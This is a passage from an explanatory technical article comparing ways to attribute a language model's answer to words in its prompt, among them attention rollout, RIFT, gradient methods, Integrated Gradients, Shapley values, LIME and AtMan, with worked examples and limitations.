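If every link had the same weight *c*, each route would add *c* to the power of *L* to the rollout score, so the word with the most routes would score highest. Flow would grow more slowly, as *c*(*d* + 1), because the routes share links, but the earliest word would still have the highest score.

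A further argument about flow also applies to real weights, which are unequal. Information from a word can enter the answer position in the last layer only from that word's own position or a later one, so the flow can't exceed the sum of the last layer's weights on those positions. This limit is higher for earlier words because the sum includes more positions. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, the flow exactly equalled this limit, which explains why the words always came out in order.

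Jin and colleagues originally expected a different all-routes score to work. This score treats the links as wires in an electrical circuit and lets current spread over all of them. In one version, giving every wire the same strength left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99, so the ranking depended hardly at all on the model's actual link strengths.

A bias towards certain positions can be accurate, since position affects how much a model uses a word. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that the rule against drawing on later tokens pushes attention towards the start of the text as layers accumulate. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add that the information each token keeps pulls the other way, towards recent tokens. They replaced rollout's fixed half-and-half mix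 with an estimate for each layer. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, this brought rollout's average profile by position about 85 percent closer to the measured influence. But this result concerns averages over many texts. Knowing that early words matter more on average may not help decide whether "warfarin" or "father" mattered in one question. In Jin and colleagues' prompts, the measured effects had almost no relation to position.

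The study by Jin and colleagues also does not rule out a corrected version of flow, because they did not test one. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) divide the flow by a term that depends on the token's position, chosen so that all tokens score the same when all weights are equal.

### Scoring only the best route

RIFT avoids the counting problem by scoring each word on its single best route. Each link has a resistance of 1 divided by its weight, and a route's resistance is the sum over its links. In the three-token example, the routes from "warfarin" have resistances of 4.3, 15 and 11.7. RIFT inverts the lowest to get a score of 1/4.3, or about 0.23. A single weak link gives a route a high resistance, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100. If all links were equal, every word would get the same score, however far back it was.

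RIFT's correlation with measured effects was between 0.52 and 0.68 across the nine combinations of model and task set, higher than that of closeness, rollout and flow in every one. The effects measured with two random replacements of the same word correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, but averaging them gives a steadier measure. Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that a perfect method could reach 0.86 to 0.91 against that average, so RIFT leaves room for improvement. On the Wikipedia questions, RIFT ranked the answer word first in 55 of 64 prompts for Qwen3 and 60 of 64 for Llama, while none of the other three methods did so in more than 13. RIFT took about a millisecond per prompt, compared with several seconds for replacing every word in turn.

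This is good evidence that attention weights can predict which words have an effect. Much of the success, however, comes from distinguishing the relevant record from everything else. On the artificial tasks, a score that only marked the words of the relevant record would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than RIFT's. Among the remaining words, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although their effects were small and hard to measure. The search for a route may also matter less than it seems. A simpler score, the largest attention weight from the answer position to each word in any layer, came within 0.05 of RIFT in three of the nine sets but fell behind by up to 0.20 in the others.

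The prompts were short, at most 307 tokens, and every answer was a single token. More importantly, the models could copy nearly all the answers from the prompt. The "No" about ibuprofen does not appear in the father's question, so the model has to infer it, and it is unclear whether one strong route would still predict the effects. A developer trying this on a large chat model would also need the attention weights from every layer, which the fast software that usually runs such models does not return.

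### What travels along the route

RIFT also returns the route, which looks like a step towards the strong claim. For the word that held the answer, information on the best route almost always stayed at the word's position for many layers, jumped once to the answer position and remained there. In the two smaller Qwen3 models, the jump on the artificial tasks was usually at layer 20 of 28. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model may read out the answer at this layer, but they did not intervene there to check. They replaced words in the prompt, which tests whether the score predicts a word's effect, but not whether the effect travels by the route RIFT found.

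Even a confirmed route would show only where information moved and in which layer. If the best route from "warfarin" moved to the answer position at layer 20, the vector there might by then represent *blood thinner* or *already on medication*, and the route would look the same in both cases.

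## Highlights computed from gradients

Gradients come closer than attention weights to supporting the weak claim, because they measure how the output responds to a change in the input. But that change is far smaller than any edit a user could make.

### Sensitivity to a tiny change

A gradient measures how much a logit changes when a token's vector changes slightly, since the word itself can't change by a tiny amount. If raising one number in the vector for "warfarin" by 0.001 raises the logit of "No" by 0.0003, the slope for that number is 0.3. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each number in the vector. Software computes the gradients for all tokens at once by working backwards through the model from the chosen logit.

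There are two common ways to turn a token's slopes into the single score an interface needs. The gradient length is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the products. Suppose, unrealistically, that the vector for "warfarin" has only two numbers, 2 and 1, with slopes of 0.3 and −0.4. The gradient length is 0.5, and gradient times input is 0.3 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2.

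The gradient length is the fastest rate at which the logit could change if the vector shifted slightly. It is never negative, so it doesn't separate words that favour "No" from words that count against it. Gradient times input can be positive or negative, and it can be read roughly as the effect of shrinking the vector to zero. Here, that would lower the logit by 0.2 if the slopes stayed the same all the way, but they rarely do in a model with dozens of layers.

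### A tool for people who write prompts

Google's Sequence Salience, described in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024), displays both of these scores. The user enters a prompt, runs the model and clicks on part of the answer. The tool computes the gradients for that part and shades all the text before it, including earlier sentences of the answer. The user can also enter a different answer and see which words would make the model more likely to give it.

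Prompts can run to thousands of tokens, so the tool can add up the scores by word, sentence, line or paragraph. Summing favours long passages. A 20-token sentence with a score of 0.02 per token totals 0.40, more than the 0.30 for a two-token phrase with a score of 0.15 per token. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long passages may look too important but, based on anecdotal evidence, don't consider this a major problem.

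In the main example, a developer is building a feature that recommends dishes. The prompt contains three worked examples, followed by a customer who can't eat eggs and is considering quiche Lorraine. The model writes that the quiche contains eggs, then that it's "worth trying". When the developer clicks on the "worth trying" sentence, strong shading appears on a line in the second worked example. That line is a note that onion soup contains onions, which the customer in that example dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, probably because of a copying error.

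The strongly shaded line was correct, and the developer found the mistake by reading on. The highlight was still useful because it narrowed down where to look. The developer has to correct the mistake and run the model again to find out whether it caused the bad recommendation.

Sensible highlights can reveal little about the steps between a model's input and its answer. In another example, a model got an arithmetic problem wrong, and its highlights were spread evenly over the earlier answers in the text. After the developer removed some annotations from the prompt, the highlights concentrated on the numbers the model needed, but the model still miscalculated.

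The tool is for developers, though Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* also encourages them to involve colleagues from policy and legal teams. It has built-in support for Gemma, Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-2. It needs access to the model's internals, so someone using a chat app can't apply it to the model behind the app. Tenney and colleagues describe such scores as useful heuristics but concede that most methods of this kind "do not causally predict model behavior".

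### When the slope is zero

A gradient can be zero for an input that strongly affects the output. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the gradient length and gradient times input are both zero. Yet changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Saturation could happen with the word "warfarin". If the word provides more than enough evidence of danger, weakening it a little doesn't change the answer, but removing it does.

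Probabilities also level off, or saturate, near 0 and 1. When "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the slope of the probability *p* with respect to the gap between their logits is *p*(1 − *p*), which is about 0.11 at 88 percent and 0.01 at 99 percent. This shrinks every word's score by the same factor, so the ranking of the words doesn't change. Saturation inside the model is a bigger problem when it affects one word but not the others, because it can then change the ranking.

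Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages the slope over a whole path instead of measuring it at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline *b* to the actual input *x*. The score for input number *j* is:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

The symbol ∂f/∂xⱼ is the slope for that number, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For the function above, with *x* = 2 and a baseline of 0:

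1. The points on the path are 2α.
2. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so it averages 0.5.
3. The input moved a distance of 2, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

In practice, software averages the gradient at a limited number of points, often 20, which takes about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at *x*, the result here is 0.9 or 1.0, depending on which slope the software uses at the corner of the function.

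The exact score, 1, equals f(2) − f(0). This illustrates completeness, the property that the scores for all inputs add up to the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on the baseline. It holds because each small step along the path changes the output by the sum of every input's slope times its movement, and these changes add up to the total difference. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its vector.

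Suppose the gap in favour of "No" is 2 for the father's question and −1 for the baseline. The scores must then add up to 3, perhaps 1.6 for "warfarin", 1.1 for "ibuprofen" and 0.3 for everything else. Completeness fixes only this total, so removing "warfarin" would not necessarily reduce the gap by 1.6. All the words change together along the path, and if two words matter only in combination, the method splits their joint effect between their scores. Deleting one of them can then change the gap by more than its score.

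### The baseline decides the score

In the saturation example, with the same function and input, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1, a baseline of 0.5 gives 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0. A score of 0 is correct in the last case because moving from 1 to 2 does not change the output.

For text, the baseline in Integrated Gradients might be a vector of zeros, a padding token (filler that makes texts equally long), a mask token or a different word. The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. In the planted-cue tests by Bastings and colleagues, switching from zeros to the mask token more than doubled the precision of Integrated Gradients on one task.

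The scores have a clear causal meaning if the baseline is the father's question with only "warfarin" changed to another drug name of the same length in tokens. Every other word has the same vector in both versions, so its xⱼ − bⱼ is zero and its score is zero. By completeness, the score for "warfarin" equals the entire change in the output, which is exactly the effect of swapping the two names. The developer could get the same number without gradients by running the model once on each version.

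### Jacobian Scopes

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, January 2026) goes back to the plain gradient, which needs no baseline. It defines three scores, each the length of a gradient, which differ in what the gradient describes.

- **Semantic Scope** uses the logit of one chosen token, so it is the ordinary gradient length.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small shift of the model's final vector would most change the probabilities of all possible next tokens.
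- **Temperature Scope** uses the length of that final vector, which affects how strongly the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens.

All three are fast. On one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, less than the 0.069 seconds the model needed for its prediction.

Liu and colleagues tested gradient-based highlights on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 story passages from the LAMBADA dataset, where the last word depends on distant context, and 1,000 German–English translations. For each method, they replaced the top-scored 5, 10 and 20 percent of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell.

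The best Scope significantly outperformed the best older gradient method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients clearly did better on translations with the largest Gemma model. The margins were often small. For the smallest Llama model on LAMBADA, Fisher Scope scored 1.32, gradient times input 1.28, Integrated Gradients 1.19 and random highlighting 0.26 (higher scores mean larger drops). The comparison also slightly favours the Scopes, because it takes the best of three Scopes but the best of only two older methods, and selects them on the same passages used for the significance tests.

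Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope did well without information about which word was correct. This is useful for translation, where several words may be acceptable. But neither method can explain why the model wrote "No" rather than "Yes", because neither compares the two answers.

Liu and colleagues blame the weaker results of Integrated Gradients on their all-zeros baseline. Near that baseline, the input resembles no real text. In one sentence they examined in detail, the gradients near the baseline were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, a tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first tokens whatever they are. The plain gradient linked the model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients obscured this link by giving high scores to early tokens.

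That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one sentence. Their version of Integrated Gradients also differs from the usual one because it takes the norm of each token's vector of scores instead of the sum. The resulting token scores have no sign and no longer add up to the change in the output.

How the experimenter represents a missing word can also change the test result. With the smallest Gemma model on LAMBADA, Integrated Gradients scored 0.69 and Fisher Scope 1.67 when zero vectors replaced the tokens. When a padding token replaced them instead, every gradient method scored 0.80 or 0.81, so Fisher Scope lost its large advantage. Random highlighting scored 0.63. On the Llama and Qwen models, the Scopes kept their lead.

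Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that their method doesn't take the model's internal structure into account. A gradient adds up a word's influence over every route through the model, so it can't separate the interaction route from the caution route.

### Training a model to recognize a missing word

Guide Labs tried to solve the baseline problem during training. Because Steerling-8B learned from masked text, the mask token's vector came to represent "no information at this position", and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. When they later trained the model on conversations, they also masked words in the user's messages, even though the model only had to predict the final reply, so questions with masked words still resembled its training data.

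A trained mask is a better baseline for Integrated Gradients than a vector of zeros, but only the ends of the path are states the model was trained on. In training, each position held either a complete word or a mask. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through such states, but between its ends it passes through blends, such as 40 percent "warfarin" and 60 percent mask, which never occurred in training.

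There is also a gap between what the paper sets out to measure and what it computes. It defines a word's importance as the change in the logit when the mask replaces that word alone, then calculates the scores with Integrated Gradients. Its formula describes the path of a single token without specifying what happens to the others. If the others stay in place, completeness guarantees that the score matches the effect of masking the word, apart from numerical error, and it would be simpler to mask the word directly. If all the words change together, as they usually do in Integrated Gradients, the score may differ from that effect.

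The paper's evaluations do not compare Steerling-8B's input scores with measured effects, so it is unknown how well the scores meet the paper's own agreement condition, which requires scores to predict the effects of interventions. All four of the paper's interpretability measures concern a separate layer of concepts inside the model. The input scores would be easy to test by masking each word in turn and comparing the change in the logit with the word's score.

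### The same score for opposite behaviour

Even with a sensible baseline, there is a limit to what Integrated Gradients can guarantee. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on the baseline. If there are several baselines, the method uses their average output.
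- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score is the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a removal method based on Shapley values. For a model with one input, completeness alone determines the score: the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline. The model's behavior at other input values doesn't affect the score.

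The table shows four invented models with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Complete score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three models have the same score, but slightly increasing the input raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. The fourth model scores zero, even though its output responds to the input as strongly as the first model's.

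The proof generalizes this construction. It takes any two ways a model might behave near the actual input, such as rising and falling, and extends each with straight-line pieces away from that neighbourhood. It adjusts these pieces until both models get the same score, so someone who sees only the scores cannot tell the models apart.

This requires a class of models rich enough to include all these extensions. Reasonably sized neural networks satisfy this condition if they use ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged, because they can reproduce any function made of straight-line pieces. The baseline, or at least some baselines if there are several, must also lie outside the neighbourhood.

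Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether the output rises or falls. Let *a* be the probability of a correct decision for the hardest model whose output rises, and *b* the same for the hardest model whose output falls. According to the theorem, *a* + *b* can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that limit (0.5 + 0.5), as does always answering "rising" (1 + 0), so the scores can't guarantee better decisions than guessing. The same limit applies to deciding whether an input matters at all near its current value.

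Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a worst case might be rare in practice. They prove that for a simple family of curves, *a*xⁿ − x with a randomly chosen *a*, the score and the slope have different signs between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all the experiments, Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing at predicting which way to change an input and at detecting whether a small change mattered. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

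### What the theorems leave open

None of these experiments used a language model, and the theorems assume continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, such as words.

The theorems rule out a guarantee, but a particular trained model may still behave well. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Integrated Gradients consistently beat random highlighting at finding tokens whose removal mattered. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because replacing a word with a blank is a different intervention from changing it slightly. In the table above, the complete score gives the exact effect of moving from 1 to the baseline and leaves out only the behaviour near 1. With several words, though, each word's score is again a share of their joint effect.

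The theorems don't apply to plain gradients because they aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to an input, provided the neighbourhood is small enough. The saturation example shows how the gradient can fail for larger changes.

The theorems also don't apply to someone who tests the model directly. To find out whether an input matters within some range, a tester can try *n* random values from the range and check whether any moves the output by more than a chosen amount ε. This test never gives a false positive. If the input matters, the chance of detecting it is at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, where δ is the width of the range and *L* is a limit on how fast the output can change. For example, if 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, the chance is at least about 88 percent with 20 runs and 99 percent with 44.

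The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs can change at once. For ten pixels of an image, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly 20,000 runs to detect an effect more than 90 percent of the time. Replacing "warfarin" alone with ten other drug names takes only ten runs, but the father's question has 12 words, which can be kept or deleted in 4,096 ways.

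## Highlights computed by removing or suppressing words

A developer who wants to know whether "warfarin" affected the answer can remove the word and run the model again. This is an intervention, so it tests the weak claim directly. Deciding which words to remove together is hard, because words often affect an answer in combination and there are far too many combinations to try.

### Removing one word at a time

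Let *f* be the output to explain, such as the probability of "No". Leave-one-out scoring gives word *i* this score:

score(*i*) = *f*(all words) − *f*(all words except *i*)

A text with *n* words takes *n* + 1 runs, one for the full text and one for each word, so the father's question takes 13. A negative score means the word counted against the answer.

The method doesn't need access to the model's internals. Leap, an interpretability company, built an open-source tool called PIZZA that computes such scores even for closed models like ChatGPT. In its example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", John enters the room, and GPT-3.5 is asked to say in one word what John thinks is in the box. The model got it wrong. "Apple" scored 0.36 and the "word" in "Answer in 1 word" scored 0.31, while the label, which John could read, scored only 0.09. These scores led the developers to suspect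 the one-word limit, and when they changed that instruction, the model gave a better answer.

For long prompts, PIZZA can use fewer runs by first removing large overlapping chunks, then splitting only those whose removal has enough effect. This is probably why every token from "box is labelled" to "John" has the same score. If only a tenth of the prompt matters, the search takes a fraction of *n* runs, but in a bad case it can take 4*n* or more. The search can also miss information that appears in two chunks, since removing either one may change nothing.

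### LIME and Shapley values

LIME and Shapley values both remove several words at once. *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, by Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, describes how each applies to models that write replies.

LIME works in three steps:

1. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
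3. It fits a simple formula that predicts the output by adding up one number for each word present.

The numbers φᵢ are the scores, and LIME chooses them to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [*f*(z) − *c* − Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ]²

The outer sum runs over the copies. For each copy, zᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and *c* is a constant, which some versions leave out. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original text grows, and the developer sets the width σ. The developer also chooses the number of copies (one run each). With too few copies, the scores depend heavily on which words happened to be missing. ContextCite, a method for tracing answers to their sources, fits the same kind of formula to whole sentences.

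Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text in random order and noting how much the output changes as each one arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(S with *i*) − *f*(S)]

Here S runs over every set of words that excludes *i*, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before *i*.

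The invented probabilities for the father's question illustrate the calculation for the two drug names, with the other words left in place. The probability of "No" is 0.40 with neither name, 0.57 with only "warfarin", 0.45 with only "ibuprofen" and 0.88 with both. "Warfarin" raises the probability by 0.17 if it is added first and by 0.43 if it is added second, an average of 0.30. "Ibuprofen" raises it by 0.05 or 0.31, an average of 0.18. The two averages add up to 0.48, which is the effect of deleting both names, whereas the leave-one-out scores added up to 0.74. But a user who deleted only "warfarin" would see the probability drop by 0.43, the leave-one-out score, rather than by 0.30.

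Exact Shapley values require running the model on every combination of words, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n words. The 12 words of the father's question would take 4,096 runs, and 30 words would take more than a billion. In practice, software such as SHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations. Sampling a hundred random orders of the 12 words would take about 1,100 runs.

Different parts of a chat model's answer may also depend on different parts of the question, so Tuan and colleagues compute a score for each pairing of an input segment with an output segment. Such scores are computed with the earlier part of the answer held fixed, so they miss any influence that a word has through that earlier text.

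### AtMan and Luminous

Aleph Alpha added its own removal method, AtMan, to its Luminous models in April 2023. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) objected that LIME and SHAP need several hundred thousand runs, which is impractical for a large model. The number depends partly on settings, but a company that wants to explain every answer needs a method that uses less compute.

AtMan leaves all the words in the text and makes it harder for the model to draw on one of them:

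1. Run the model on the prompt and the answer, and record the loss on the answer. For a single token, this is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so a high loss means an unlikely token.
2. Pick one token in the prompt. In every layer and every head, multiply the attention scores for drawing on that token by 0.1 before softmax turns them into weights.
3. Record the new loss. The token's attribution score is the new loss minus the original one.
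4. Repeat for each of the other tokens.

In the paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The original loss is 1.72, or a probability of about 18 percent. "Burgers" gets the highest score, 14.2. It isn't clear whether 14.2 is the new loss or the increase, but either way the probability of "fries" falls below one in a million.

Multiplying a token's score by 0.1 suppresses the token only if the score is positive. In the earlier attention example, with scores of 3, 2 and 1, cutting the 3 for "warfarin" to 0.3 lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.12. But a score of −3 rises to −0.3, which gives the token more weight. The version Aleph Alpha shipped avoids this. According to Aleph Alpha's *Explanation*, a reference page for developers, the default is to add the logarithm of 0.1 to the score, which always cuts the token's weight to a tenth relative to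 the others.

AtMan needs about as much memory as an ordinary run of the model, while the gradient-based method that Deiseroth and colleagues compared it with needs more than twice as much. But AtMan took one to three seconds of computation to explain an image of 144 tokens, roughly ten times as long as the gradient-based method. Its runs are independent, so anyone with enough processors can do them all at once. AtMan can also suppress whole chunks of text, which let Deiseroth and colleagues explain an employment contract of about 500 tokens with only about 50 runs.

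The method also keeps the sentence intact, which weakens the objection that deletion produces text unlike anything in training. However, it intervenes on the model's internal state, and a user can't reduce a word to one-tenth strength when writing a prompt. The score measures a causal effect, but testing whether changing the word changes the answer requires editing the prompt.

Deiseroth and colleagues mainly tested AtMan against human markings. On questions about short passages, an average of 73.7 percent of its attribution fell on the words people marked as the answer. The best competitor, which combines attention with gradients, was only slightly lower at 72.7 percent, and Integrated Gradients reached 49.5 percent. Agreement with human markings is evidence of plausibility. The questions were simple lookups, so the model probably used the marked words, but the test did not measure that.

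AtMan highlights only parts of the input, not the background information the model uses to answer. When the model was asked which country the employment contract was based on, AtMan highlighted the part that mentioned Michigan, but the model had to supply the fact that Michigan is in the United States. Similarly, Scientific American's *New Tool Reveals How AI Makes Decisions* notes that AtMan can't explain where Luminous got the information that people eat burgers with fries.

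Aleph Alpha (2023) was more ambitious in its announcement, promising transparency for "critical tasks in law, healthcare, and banking". The feature has outlasted the company's plans to build leading language models, which it turned away from in September 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, as saying that having a European one was "not sufficient as a business model". According to the European Open Source AI Index, the company now lists Luminous as deprecated.

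The explanation function moved to a later product, PhariaAI, and Aleph Alpha's *The PhariaInference API* still lists it. *Explainability*, a page in the same documentation, confirms that the function uses AtMan and presents it as describing the "thinking" behind an answer, which overstates what a list of influential words can show. The release notes in Aleph Alpha's *PhariaAI v1.260600.0* deprecate the "luminous worker", a component of the software that runs the models, and it is unclear whether the function would still work without that component. The function's future also depends on the plans of a new owner, because Aleph Alpha agreed in September 2026 to combine with the Canadian company Cohere under Cohere's name (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*).

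### Two words joined by AND or by OR

Suppose a model has two input words, A and B, each present (1) or absent (0), and outputs 1 or 0. One version outputs 1 only if both words are present (AND), and another outputs 1 if at least one is present (OR).

| A | B | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The user's text contains both words, so the AND and OR versions both output 1. In the father's question, "warfarin" and "ibuprofen" would behave like AND if the model answered "No" only when both drugs were present. "Warfarin" and "He's on blood thinners" would behave like OR if either were enough to make ibuprofen look dangerous. A user would want to know which applies, because changing just one of them would change the answer under AND but not under OR.

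**Leave-one-out** compares the last row with the rows where one word is missing. For AND, removing either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so both words score 1. For OR, removing either word changes nothing, so both score 0, the same as two words that never affect the output.

**Shapley values** average each word's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the words. For AND, the first word added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, and the reverse holds for OR. Each word comes first in one order and second in the other, so it gets one half for both AND and OR.

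Integrated Gradients needs a function that is also defined for inputs between 0 and 1. The product AB works for AND, and A + B − AB works for OR. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The slope with respect to A is α for AND and 1 − α for OR, and both slopes average one half over the path. Any function that treats the two words alike will give each of them a score of one half, because the scores must add up to 1.

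LIME can give either kind of result, depending on how it weights the four rows. If all four count equally, every word scores one half, and AND and OR differ only in the constant *c* (−0.25 for AND, 0.25 for OR), which an interface would not display. If the width σ is so small that the row with both words missing has almost no weight, LIME gives nearly the same scores as leave-one-out.

| Measurement | AND | OR | Two ignored words |
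|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. Leave-one-out correctly predicts what happens when the user removes one word, and a score of 0 misleads only someone who concludes that the word played no part. Shapley values show that both words contributed, but a user who sees two equally dark words can't tell whether changing one of them would be enough.

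Removing the words one at a time and then together distinguishes all three cases. If the output depends on both words being present (AND), each single removal and the joint removal have an effect of 1. If either word is enough (OR), only the joint removal has an effect. If the model uses neither word, no removal has an effect.

The father's question has 12 words and 66 pairs of words, so testing every word and every pair takes 79 runs, including one for the full text. A document of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, which would take almost six days to test at one second per run. If the document contained the same information three times, testing pairs would still miss it, because removing any two copies would leave the third. Testing every set of three words would take about 166 million more runs.

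One shortcut is to keep a single word and remove all the others. This takes only about *n* more runs, and in the two-word example it gives 0 for AND and 1 for OR, but on real questions it would usually leave too little text for a sensible answer. A chunked search like PIZZA's can also reveal redundancy by accident. If removing a paragraph changes the answer but removing any single sentence from it doesn't, several of those sentences probably contain the same information.

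Redundancy also affects the detection of hallucinations, a use that Aleph Alpha recommends. In one example in its documentation, a model answers a question from its general knowledge, and Aleph Alpha concludes that the answer is a hallucination because the supplied text contributes nothing to it. But if the text gives a contract's start date in two sentences, suppressing either one alone may leave the loss unchanged, and a well-supported answer would then look like a hallucination.

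### Suppressing similar tokens together

Deiseroth and colleagues write that suppressing single tokens "would often fail" for inputs with redundant information, so they suppress similar tokens at the same time.

AtMan compares the vectors of the input tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. When it suppresses a token, it also suppresses every token with a similarity *s* of at least 0.7, multiplying each similar token's attention scores by 1 − 0.9*s*. A similarity of 0.8 reduces a token's scores to 28 percent of their original values, while a similarity of 0.6 leaves them unchanged. The number of runs stays the same, because the similarities determine which tokens to suppress together.

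In the OR example, this works if A and B are similar enough. Suppressing A also suppresses B, the output falls to 0, and both words score 1 instead of 0. But both words also score 1 under AND, so the method no longer distinguishes AND from OR. A developer could tell them apart by computing the scores with and without similar-token suppression. Scores that rise from 0 to 1 would indicate OR, and scores that stay at 1 would fit AND. This takes about 2*n* runs, far fewer than testing every pair.

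AtMan's weak point is its measure of similarity, which compares the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has combined information from different words. "Warfarin" and "thinners" carry the same information in the father's question, but their initial vectors may not be similar. The vectors for two drug names might well be similar even though the names play different roles, and AtMan would then suppress "ibuprofen" along with "warfarin" and make their separate effects hard to distinguish.

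Deiseroth and colleagues demonstrated the benefit of similar-token suppression only on images, where one object covers many neighbouring patches and the image encoder's training makes similarity a good guide to shared content. In their example, the model can still recognize a panda after one patch of it is suppressed. They suggest that a separate language model such as BERT might provide better similarities for text. In the product, similar-token suppression is off by default, so developers who keep the default get single-token scores, which can miss the influence of redundant words.

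### Would a highlight reveal discrimination?

Björn Deiseroth told Scientific American that AtMan could help check a bank's credit decisions: "Did the AI use discriminatory characteristics such as skin color, gender, and so on?" The AtMan paper's experiments cover questions about texts and images, not credit applications. The AND/OR example gives reason to doubt the claim, because an application can reveal the same characteristic in several ways.

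Suppose a bank's model reads an application from "Ms Anna" somebody, with these invented probabilities of approval:

| Application | Probability of approval (invented) |
|---|---|
| as written | 0.60 |
| "Ms" removed | 0.61 |
| "Anna" removed | 0.61 |
| both removed | 0.72 |
| "Mr" and "Thomas" instead | 0.80 |

Leave-one-out gives "Ms" and "Anna" an effect of only 0.01 each, so it would highlight income, debts and other ordinary factors. An auditor could easily conclude that gender played no role, although the same application from a man has a much better chance.

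Shapley values would do better here, giving each word −0.06. But a real application might also mention maternity leave, a women's college and a job that few men do. If six such details carried the same information, and removing all of them made a difference of 0.12, their average share would be only 0.02.

Skin colour is a harder case because an application may not mention it. The model could still use the applicant's postcode as a proxy for it. A dark highlight on the postcode would show that it mattered, but not whether the model treated it as a sign of skin colour or of local house prices. To find out, the auditor would need to know the mediator. Approval rates by group could reveal unequal treatment but wouldn't settle that question.

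If removing "Ms" alone raised the probability from 0.60 to 0.80, the bank would have good evidence that its model uses gender, but a low score for "Ms" is no evidence that it doesn't. A better test is to change every known sign of gender together, as in the last row of the table, and repeat this for many applications. This takes few runs, but it works only if the auditor knows what to change.

Patrick Schramowski, another of AtMan's developers, suggested in the same article that a bank could turn off the model's focus on sensitive words. In the example, turning off "Ms" would barely change the applicant's chances, because the model could still use "Anna".

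### Averaging over every possible replacement

The averaging method that Shilpika and colleagues published in May 2026 gives the token at a certain position this score:

score = ln [P(answer | prompt) / Σ *w*(*v*) × P(answer | prompt with *v* in that position)]

The sum runs over all tokens *v* in the model's vocabulary, including the original. The weight *w*(*v*) is the probability of finding *v* in that position, given the rest of the prompt. A chat model predicts each token only from the ones before it, so it doesn't provide this probability directly. Shilpika and colleagues calculate it with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of *v* after the earlier words by the probability of the later words after *v*, then rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

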